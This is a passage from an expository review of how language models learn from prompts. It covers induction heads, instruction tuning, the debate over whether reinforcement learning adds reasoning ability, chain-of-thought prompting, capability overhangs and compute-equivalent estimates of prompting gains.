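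The theory explains why noise would hurt larger models more, but a prompt in which every label is flipped follows a consistent rule and contains no noise. In the simplified transformer for linear functions, as in von Oswald's construction, the prediction is a weighted sum of the answers in the demonstrations. Reversing the sign of every answer therefore reverses the prediction exactly, so a small model would flip as readily as a large one. The simplified transformer has no equivalent of a learned meaning for "positive", and that learned meaning is presumably what makes flipping hard for a small language model.

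### Induction heads

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured in-context learning differently and found that it hardly depends on model size. They also identified a circuit that may be responsible for most in-context learning.

The small networks used the same kind of circuit, with two attention heads in different layers, to count transitions in Markov chains. Suppose a novel mentions a family called the Dursleys, and the model splits the name into several tokens, the last two being "urs" and "leys". The first head marks "leys" as having followed "urs". When "urs" comes up again, the second head, called an induction head, finds that mark and raises the probability of "leys".

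An induction head can complete a pattern that the model never saw in training, because it applies the same rule to any pair of tokens. The same rule can also make predictions worse, as in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" follows the first uses of "Mrs", so a model with induction heads becomes worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

This kind of copying is not enough to classify a film review. If every label in the prompt follows an arrow, an induction head at the last arrow will raise the probability of every label that followed an earlier one. To choose between the labels, the model must also compare the new review with the earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some induction heads make such comparisons by matching similar tokens instead of identical ones.

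Yang and colleagues found that the induction heads in their models overlapped heavily with the heads that recognize the set of possible labels, and much less with those that pick the right one. The strongest tenth of the induction heads ranked around the top 20% of all heads for recognizing the labels, but only around the middle for picking the right one. Induction heads may therefore help more with locating a task than with learning it, even though they can copy patterns that are new to the model.

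To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. The difference in loss was about 0.4 nats, so the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability with more text to go on. The difference was nearly the same for a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters.

In-context learning improved suddenly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, while induction heads were forming. Models with a single layer can't form these heads and improved little until the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough. In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. For large models, the only evidence was that the heads formed at the same time as the improvement, which some other change could also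 explain.

Few-shot scores can improve a lot with model size even if this kind of in-context learning, as measured by loss, is the same at every size. A few-shot score also depends on the model's skill at the task, which grows with size. Loss is averaged over all kinds of text, where later tokens are often easier to predict because a name or phrase is repeated. Translation and arithmetic are too rare in that text to affect the average much.

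Larger models also gained most of their advantage over smaller ones within the first ten tokens of a text, before this measure starts. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge of the world may need less context. They add that a 0.4-nat drop in loss is probably harder to achieve when the loss starts lower, so larger models could be learning better from context even when the scores are equal. Their comparison stops at 13 billion parameters, well short of GPT-3's size.

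Even so, this is evidence against the strongest form of step 4. A basic ability to pick up patterns from the prompt appears early in training and in models far smaller than GPT-3, though larger models may use it on harder patterns.

### Tests since 2025

Recent studies have not found a size below which models can't learn flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reports that eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters never learned them, with an "override rate" of exactly zero. But a model of any size would score zero, because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which are always different.

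The study's accuracies are more useful. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 92.5% of film reviews right with eight correctly labelled demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. Like the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, it had stopped following the labels' usual meaning without learning the reverse. One flipped demonstration lowered its accuracy on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40. Accuracy might well have kept falling with more demonstrations, and Wei and colleagues had used 32 for tasks with two categories. Six of the eight models were also instruction-tuned, which had made it harder for PaLM to follow flipped labels.

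*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* provides contrary evidence. In it, some models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters gained little or nothing from ordinary demonstrations but did better on flipped labels as the number of demonstrations grew. Their designs differ from GPT-3's, and the models that relied on self-attention improved the most. The two studies also use different standards, and a model can get steadily better at giving flipped answers while still giving the original answer most of the time.

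*AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of learning. It uses newly invented rules in every prompt, so that a model cannot know the answer from training. In one task, the input is two spoken digits with a drum sound between them. The drum sound stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and only the demonstrations show which.

With five demonstrations, three successive generations of the Qwen audio model scored 32.7%, 83.7% and 98.7% on this task, where guessing gives about 33%. The newest, which has 30 billion parameters, reached 91.7% with one demonstration. These models differ in their training as well as their size, so we can't attribute the improvement to size alone.

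The newest Qwen model also inferred from five demonstrations that the label was the number of drum hits in a recording, and it got 68.3% right. When the label was the length of a noise in seconds, it got 8.0% right, while guessing would get 5%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to poor perception of time, which is a lack of skill rather than a failure to learn the rule.

A clearer limit on learning appeared when a sum had two drum sounds, each standing for a different operation. The newest Qwen model scored 10.0% on these sums, no better than guessing. It could learn from the prompt which of three familiar operations one sound stood for, but could not reliably learn and combine two such rules at once.

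## Small instruction-tuned models that beat larger untuned ones

In January 2022 OpenAI replaced GPT-3 with InstructGPT as the default in its online service. InstructGPT is a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. People preferred answers from the smallest, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the full-size GPT-3, which has 135 times as many. The further training was short, and one explanation for its effect is that it brought out abilities the models already had, as demonstrations do on the location view.

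### How the tuning works

Instruction tuning is ordinary training on a special kind of text:

1. Take a dataset with known answers, such as pairs of sentences labeled by whether the first implies the second.
2. Write templates that turn each item into a request. One reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and the answer is "yes", "maybe" or "no".
3. Do the same for dozens of other datasets and mix the results.
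4. Train the model on the mixture, so that it gives the right answers more probability.
5. Test it on a type of task that was not in the mixture, with an instruction and no demonstrations.

Many requests have no single right answer, such as a request for a story. For these, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, relied on the judgment of about 40 contractors:

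1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a number.
3. The tuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-3's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its state after the first step.

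If the reward model gives answers A and B the numbers $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

$$p(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the numbers are 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the contractors' rankings as well as possible.

### What the comparisons measured

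Two other teams had compared tuned models with GPT-3 a few months earlier. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021) introduced FLAN, a tuned Google model. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson et al., 2021) introduced T0, a tuned version of Google's T5. Unlike InstructGPT, FLAN and T0 were trained without human preferences.

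| Tuned model | Parameters | What the researchers measured | Result against the full-size GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.3 billion | Which answer people prefer | Preferred, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt |
| T0 | 11 billion | Accuracy on 11 datasets, zero-shot | Equal or better on 9 |
| FLAN | 137 billion | Scores on 25 datasets, zero-shot | Better on 20 |

InstructGPT's test prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Over half were requests for open-ended writing or ideas, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Adding a prompt that put GPT-3 into an "instruction-following" mode reduced this to 71%. That prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each had an hour to find one, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap further.

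People can prefer an answer that is no more accurate than the alternative. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and the researchers reversed most of that drop by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in.

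*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) has a cleaner comparison. The models had to remove offensive words from a sentence, and the researchers scored accuracy. The sizes of the three smaller models are estimates:

| Parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

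Model size greatly affected performance on this task, while tuning had almost no effect. A small tuned model could give answers that people preferred to GPT-3's and still fail at this task, which GPT-3 could often do.

T0's results measure accuracy, but GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it had no demonstrations. One of the 11 datasets is WiC, a word-meaning test on which GPT-3 scored zero without demonstrations. T0 also differs from GPT-3 in more than tuning, since it was built on T5, which was first trained to fill in blanks. The best control is T5 with the same prompts and no instruction tuning, and T0 beat it on every dataset. T0 also outperformed GPT-3 on the tests of whether one text implies another, but the untuned T5 did not.

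FLAN is nearly as large as GPT-3, so comparing it with its own untuned version is more useful than treating it as a small model that beat a larger one. Tuning helped on most datasets, but it helped on only three of seven tasks that already look like unfinished text, such as choosing the ending of a story. Wei and colleagues explain that instructions are largely redundant for such tasks. Instructions can even reduce accuracy. T0's accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 34% to 58% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompts.

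Wei and colleagues also tuned models of five sizes. On types of task that weren't in the tuning data, tuning improved the two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made the other three, with 8 billion or fewer, worse. They suggest that the small models had used up their capacity on the roughly 40 tasks in the tuning data. But Sanh and colleagues got an improvement at 3 billion parameters, so size alone can't be the reason. Sanh and colleagues point to the different original training of their base model, T5, and to their more varied prompts.

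### The case that the ability was already there

OpenAI itself described the result as elicitation. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it wrote that its training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. Its reason was that the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. For the largest model, tuning took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, 1.6% of the 3,640 used in the original training.

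That argument is weaker than it looks, because a small share of a huge amount can still be a lot. FLAN's tuning covered about 250 million tokens, which is one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion tokens in its original training text but over 100,000 times as much as fits in a GPT-3 prompt. A model could learn a good deal from that. FLAN and T0 do support elicitation, but because the researchers left whole types of task out of the tuning data. FLAN got better at judging whether one sentence implies another after tuning that included no examples of that task, so it must have drawn on its original training or on something it had picked up from the other tasks.

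Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. Instead of writing it, GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, also in French. Reynolds and McDonell had seen the same kind of failure in translation. InstructGPT wrote the story, although over 96% of its tuning data was in English. GPT-3 had surely learned enough French to write a story, since its training data contained far more French than the tuning could have supplied.

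Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested in *LIMA* how little tuning would be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, about 750,000 tokens, without human rankings or reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, people liked the answer from the tuned model, also called LIMA, at least as much as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65% of cases. They liked LIMA's answer at least as much as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%.

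Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. The part about knowledge is convincing, because LIMA's thousand tuning examples can't contain much of what it needs to know about parenting, cooking or physics. The evidence for the part about abilities is weaker because it comes from preference judgments, which reward a good format.

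If tuning only selects a format, a prompt should be able to do the same without changing any weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried this with a general description of a helpful assistant followed by three demonstrations, 1,011 tokens in total. The demonstrations were the same for every question and had a polished style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. OpenAI's models then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety:

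| Base model | Zero-shot | Description and three demonstrations | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

A different set of three demonstrations gave Mistral almost the same score, 4.64, and Llama 2 70B scored 4.62 with only one demonstration, an answer about renewable energy. Llama 2 could not have learned how to answer a thousand unrelated questions from that one answer. This is the best result for the location view outside translation, and it covers much more of what people use models for. But the style of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. The smaller Llama 2 scored only 3.18 with plainly written demonstrations and no description. Some of the six qualities, such as clarity and engagement, depend partly on style, so the grades may exaggerate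 how much the prompt improved the content.

Lin and colleagues also compared base and tuned models one token at a time. They had the tuned Llama 2 write an answer, then checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text. The base model would have chosen the same token 77.7% of the time, and it ranked the tuned model's token in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the other tokens concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". This measure overstates the similarity, because the base model always continues from text that the tuned model wrote. A 200-token answer would have about 16 tokens that the base model ranked fourth or lower, and if one of them is the first word of a refusal, it changes the whole answer.

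In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues (2023) extended the elicitation reading to abilities that seem to appear with size. They were responding to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Lu and colleagues argue that such abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language, and that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning without demonstrations. Even if they are right, they have explained many apparent jumps by one ability, and it is still unclear whether that ability grew gradually or appeared with size.

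### Evidence that tuning teaches something

*LIMA*'s hypothesis does badly on tasks with right and wrong answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared tuning Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples with tuning it on 1,000 examples of a single task. Single-task tuning worked far better for school mathematics and for questions that take several steps. Lin and colleagues likewise found the open models weak at coding and mathematics, whether tuned or prompted, and they accept that those areas may still need tuning. So tuning can do more than set a style. But a thousand solved problems could also bring out mathematical skill the model already had, so this is evidence against the word "superficial" more than against elicitation.

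Tuning also helps more as the training tasks become more varied. FLAN improved on new types of task as the number of groups of training tasks rose from one to seven, with no sign of leveling off, though one group, sentiment analysis, added almost nothing. T0 improved as its training datasets increased from 39 to 49 to 55. If tuning only had to get the model to follow the instruction it was given, a few types of task should have been enough.

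Variety seems to matter more than quantity. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's datasets, and separately on about a million from T0's. People judged both versions slightly worse than the one tuned on 13,000 prompts with the contractors' answers. Zhou and colleagues found that more diverse examples helped, but more examples of the same kind hardly did. This resembles the regression experiments, where a network had to be trained on enough different functions before it could handle new ones. The models may have acquired a general skill of following instructions and applied it to knowledge they already had.

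Another objection is that some of the "new" tasks resembled tasks used in training. Recognizing paraphrases is close to judging whether one sentence implies another, so Wei and colleagues left paraphrase data out of the tuning when they tested implication. Sanh and colleagues included it when they tuned T0, which may account for some of T0's success. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 43 were to prompts with a related format in the training data. LIMA did about as well on a small sample of 20 prompts without one, failing on four.

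The original training text is a bigger source of overlap. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which are effectively training data for that task. This overlap weakens the claim that models generalize to new tasks, but it supports elicitation, because the model could have learned the task before tuning.

### Training models to use demonstrations

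Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, trained small models specifically to learn from demonstrations. Each training example consisted of an instruction, a few solved cases and a new case to solve. They used over a hundred yes-or-no classification tasks for training and tested two GPT-2 models on tasks of different kinds. The score is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 50:

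| Model | Untuned, no demonstrations | Untuned, five | Tuned on instructions, no demonstrations | Tuned with demonstrations, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 345 million | 50.5 | 57.8 | 62.9 | 67.4 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 51.0 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 69.8 |

The first two columns compare GPT-2 models with and without demonstrations, a comparison Radford and colleagues never published. With an instruction alone, the untuned models did no better than guessing, and five demonstrations raised their scores by about seven points. Getting the answer format right can't explain this gain, because a model that always favored "yes" would still score 50. The effect is small, but it is direct evidence that the generation before GPT-3 benefited from demonstrations.

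Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have underestimated what large models such as GPT-3 can do with demonstrations, because nobody had trained those models to use them. The table gives this limited support, because most of the improvement came from tuning on instructions alone. Demonstrations then added about four points, fewer than they had added before tuning. But training cut the variance due to the order of the demonstrations by 83% on these tasks. At least part of the skill of using demonstrations can therefore be taught, and the models learned it from far more labeled data than any prompt could hold.

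### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

The same dispute has since extended to reasoning models. Developers take a base model, or one with some further training, have it write many solutions to a problem in mathematics or programming, and check the results automatically. Reinforcement learning then makes successful solutions more likely. This training doesn't require worked solutions, so the model could in principle acquire a new ability through trial and error.

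Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has a 0.5% chance with one attempt, 72% with 256 and 99% with 1,024. One model can therefore lead with a single attempt and trail with many, as in this invented test with two problems:

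| Model | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. They found this in mathematics, programming and problems that include images, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

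A model can reach the right answer to a math problem by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 very hard questions from a school-mathematics test, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound throughout. The researchers also checked how probable the trained model's solutions to two problems were under the base model, and found that the base model tends to write solutions of that kind.

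Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. On this evidence, distillation adds abilities, while reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones reliable.

Yue and colleagues gave the base models no demonstrations to keep the comparison fair. Without them, the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Some of the improvement on the first attempt therefore probably came from avoiding the kind of mistake that demonstrations prevent, though the base models' solutions to the hard problems suggest that they could already do the reasoning.

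Researchers have replied that the training was too short or badly arranged. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer would overtake the base model. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) argues the same for a curriculum, which controls problem difficulty as training goes on.

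*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) argues that models acquire new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. Llama-3-8B could do both steps of the reversed-antonym task but tended to skip the first, so it lacked the combination. Training that made it do both in order would let it do a task it had mostly failed, without adding a new component. Whether to call this acquisition depends on whether the term requires a new component or only a new ability.

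Small changes can also add up to a large one. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning contributes "a few decisions the base model would not make". As an invented example, suppose a proof needs 20 correct decisions in a row, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each decision to 95%, it will succeed in 36% of attempts. The base model could make each decision correctly, but nobody would have found the proof by sampling from it. By Li and Liu's standard of a practical budget, the trained model has a new ability. Yue and colleagues' evidence is mostly about problems that a base model can solve within such a budget.

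### Demonstrations in tuned and reasoning models

Demonstrations still helped the first instruction-tuned models. They improved FLAN's results on every group of tasks and made it less sensitive to how the instruction was worded. They helped most with translation, trivia and turning data into sentences, where the answer can take many forms. Wei and colleagues think the demonstrations clarified which form to use.

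Examples in the prompt do less for recent models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared prompts containing worked solutions with prompts containing only an instruction to reason step by step. For strong models, the worked solutions did not improve reasoning and mainly brought the answer into the expected format. Better solutions, written by more advanced models such as DeepSeek-R1, did not help either, and the strong models tended to ignore them. Weaker models may still benefit from examples. DeepSeek found that few-shot prompts consistently lowered R1's scores and advised users to describe the problem directly.

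If an instruction can replace demonstrations, the demonstrations probably specified the task rather than taught it. But a tuned model may need no demonstrations because it learned the task during tuning. Base models are a better test, and developers still evaluate them with demonstrations. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the length and quality of worked solutions in the prompt can substantially change base models' scores. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, longer solutions generally improved results.

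On harder problems, the developers gave the models many attempts but no demonstrations, because demonstrations can limit how long a model reasons. Two recent base models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base, solved difficult problems this way, though not often. Two others, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much worse without demonstrations. For at least the first two, demonstrations can't have been the source of the reasoning. Demonstrations affect how a model approaches a problem, including how much it writes before it answers.

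An instruction can replace demonstrations only if the user can put the task into words. In the *AudioICL-Bench* tests, the newest Qwen model had to learn what a drum sound meant from the demonstrations, and it nearly always did. Current models still learn from demonstrations when there is something new to learn, but most everyday requests don't require it.

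## Capability overhangs: abilities that better prompting later reveals

A capability overhang exists when a model has an ability that current ways of using it do not bring out. For example, the base Llama 2 models answered questions about as well as their tuned versions when the prompt included three polished demonstrations, but much worse when it did not. The ability was already in the weights, but ordinary prompting did not elicit it.

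People also use "overhang" for two other things. One is spare computing power, which lets a better method run at full scale as soon as somebody invents it. The other is ability that is easy to bring out but that few people use. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) defines the word as the gap between what models can do and what almost anyone does with them. Better prompting would not solve the problem that *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes: in some companies, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, while the rest of the organization struggles to adapt.

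It can be hard to tell an unused ability from a hidden one. Mollick did not know that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a 3D modelling program, until it did so while making a trailer for a book. An ordinary request was enough, so the ability was unknown to him but hardly hidden. *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, an issue of the newsletter Mimsical by a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, describes a case closer to a hidden ability. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming system, found a way to get finished programs from it without human intervention.

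### Chain-of-thought prompting

The best-documented case of a hidden ability is solving arithmetic word problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight demonstrations, as earlier researchers had, but wrote out the reasoning, which they called a chain of thought, before each answer. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model answered 27 after demonstrations without reasoning, but after demonstrations with reasoning it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

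They compared the two kinds of prompt on the same models. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that mostly take several steps, and MultiArith is an easier set that also takes more than one:

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, with reasoning | MultiArith, answers only | MultiArith, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
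| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | 8.7% | 32.4% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% | 44.9% |
| InstructGPT | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| InstructGPT | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | 33.8% | 91.7% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | 7.3% | 73.7% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | 42.2% | 94.7% |

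In Wei and colleagues' experiments, chain-of-thought prompting helped some models smaller than the roughly 100 billion parameters they conclude it requires. It tripled PaLM's GSM8K score at 62 billion parameters and nearly quadrupled its MultiArith score at 8 billion. The smaller LaMDA and InstructGPT models did worse with it. They wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, made arithmetic mistakes, and often never reached an answer the researchers could extract. The InstructGPT results are a poor guide to the effect of size, because the largest model had newer tuning data than the others.

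Demonstrations turned out to be unnecessary. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model respond, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. On MultiArith, the largest InstructGPT model had got 17.7% right without the phrase and got 78.7% right with it. Its GSM8K score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight ordinary demonstrations had brought the same model to only 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K. The model can't have learned arithmetic from "Let's think step by step", which contains no information about it.

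The wording mattered a great deal. These are some of the 16 phrases that Kojima and colleagues tried on MultiArith:

| Phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell suggested the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" but did not measure its effect. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts produced large gains, including in the original GPT-3 from 2020. If the online version they tested had changed little since its release, the ability went largely unmeasured for about two years.

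Some of the reported gains are less impressive. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, step-by-step prompting seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when the researchers prompted for the answer with "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. The 12.7% score, like GPT-3's zero on WiC, came from the form of the answers. With the same change to the prompt, the GSM8K gain was almost unchanged, from 12.5% to 40.5%.

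### Ability or extra computation

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can do before writing the next token. If it has to answer the cafeteria question immediately, it must do both the subtraction and the addition within that limit. If it writes "3" first, it can read the 3 back and only has to add 6. The prompt therefore lets the model do a longer calculation, and arguably does nothing more.

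Wei and colleagues tested whether extra computation explains the gain from chain-of-thought prompting by having models write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. On GSM8K, the largest LaMDA model scored 6.4% with dots, 6.5% with ordinary demonstrations and 14.3% with a chain of thought, so extra tokens alone did not help. Extra computation could still be the cause, however, because dots give the model more places to compute but cannot record the intermediate results it needs to work through a longer sequence of steps.

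In another control, the demonstrations gave the reasoning after the answer, and accuracy was only 6.1%. The model had to write the steps before its answer, since either order should have worked if the reasoning only helped it retrieve relevant knowledge.

The small models are the best evidence that computation is not enough. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM could also write out its reasoning on GSM8K, but its score fell slightly. Writing out the reasoning helped a larger model because it could already do most of the steps and put them in a sensible order. Similarly, most people would say that someone who can do long multiplication on paper but not mentally can multiply, adding "on paper" if it mattered.

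Having a model answer the same question many times can reveal still more ability. Kojima and colleagues report that the largest PaLM model scored 12.5% on GSM8K with no demonstrations and 43.0% with step-by-step prompting. It reached 70.1% when they combined step-by-step prompting with taking the most common of many answers to each question. Nothing outside the model supplied any arithmetic knowledge, so it is fair to call this the model's ability, provided that one also states how much extra computation it required.

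The case is different when a tool outside the model does part of the task. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, scored 19.1% with a chain of thought on MAWPS, a collection of short math word problems. When a calculator redid the calculations in the model's reasoning, the score rose to 42.7%. Evidently UL2 could set up many problems but needed the calculator to get the arithmetic right.

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) similarly distinguishes between more reasoning or search, which can make use of what a system already has, and new evidence or tools, which can change what it is able to do. If two equally likely situations look identical to a model but call for opposite answers, no amount of reasoning will raise its accuracy above 50%, but seeing the missing fact might.

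Scaffolding, which is code that runs a model in steps and passes information between them, can reveal an ability the model already has or add one it lacks. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train a model to do by itself what a model of the same size does inside a scaffold. The trained models still performed worse, though larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, assuming a standard conjecture about computational complexity, that a scaffold running a search can solve problems that no model of the type studied can solve with only short reasoning, and in such cases the ability belongs to the whole system.

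Scaffolds can also help just by making a model work longer. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that had the coding agent Codex stop and report when it met a difficulty. On ARC-AGI-3, a test with successive levels, the versions of the scaffold that scored higher also used more computation. The extra computation could have raised the scores, or the agents could have used more because they reached more levels and had more work to do.

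### Gains expressed as training compute

A 20-point gain in arithmetic and a 5-point gain in programming are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with the help of a new method, and a model without the method would need compute $C'$ to reach the same score. Then

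$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 29.9% with a chain of thought, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% without one. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger model took about nine times as much compute to train (540 ÷ 62). The chain of thought therefore raised the smaller model's score by more than this extra compute would have.

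Estimating how much compute a chain of thought is worth requires a guess about how models that nobody has trained would score. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters added 8.3 points without a chain of thought, nearly doubling the score. If each further ninefold increase added the same number of points, reaching 29.9% without a chain of thought would take about 200 times the smaller model's compute. If each increase nearly doubled the score instead, it would take about 50 times. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a chain of thought lowered the score, which is equivalent to using less compute.

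Davidson and colleagues worked from published results in this way and ran no experiments of their own. Some of their estimates:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
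| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Toolformer, a model tuned to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT's tuning | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

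In "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023), Davidson et al. estimate that most of the methods they studied improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. They have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative together.

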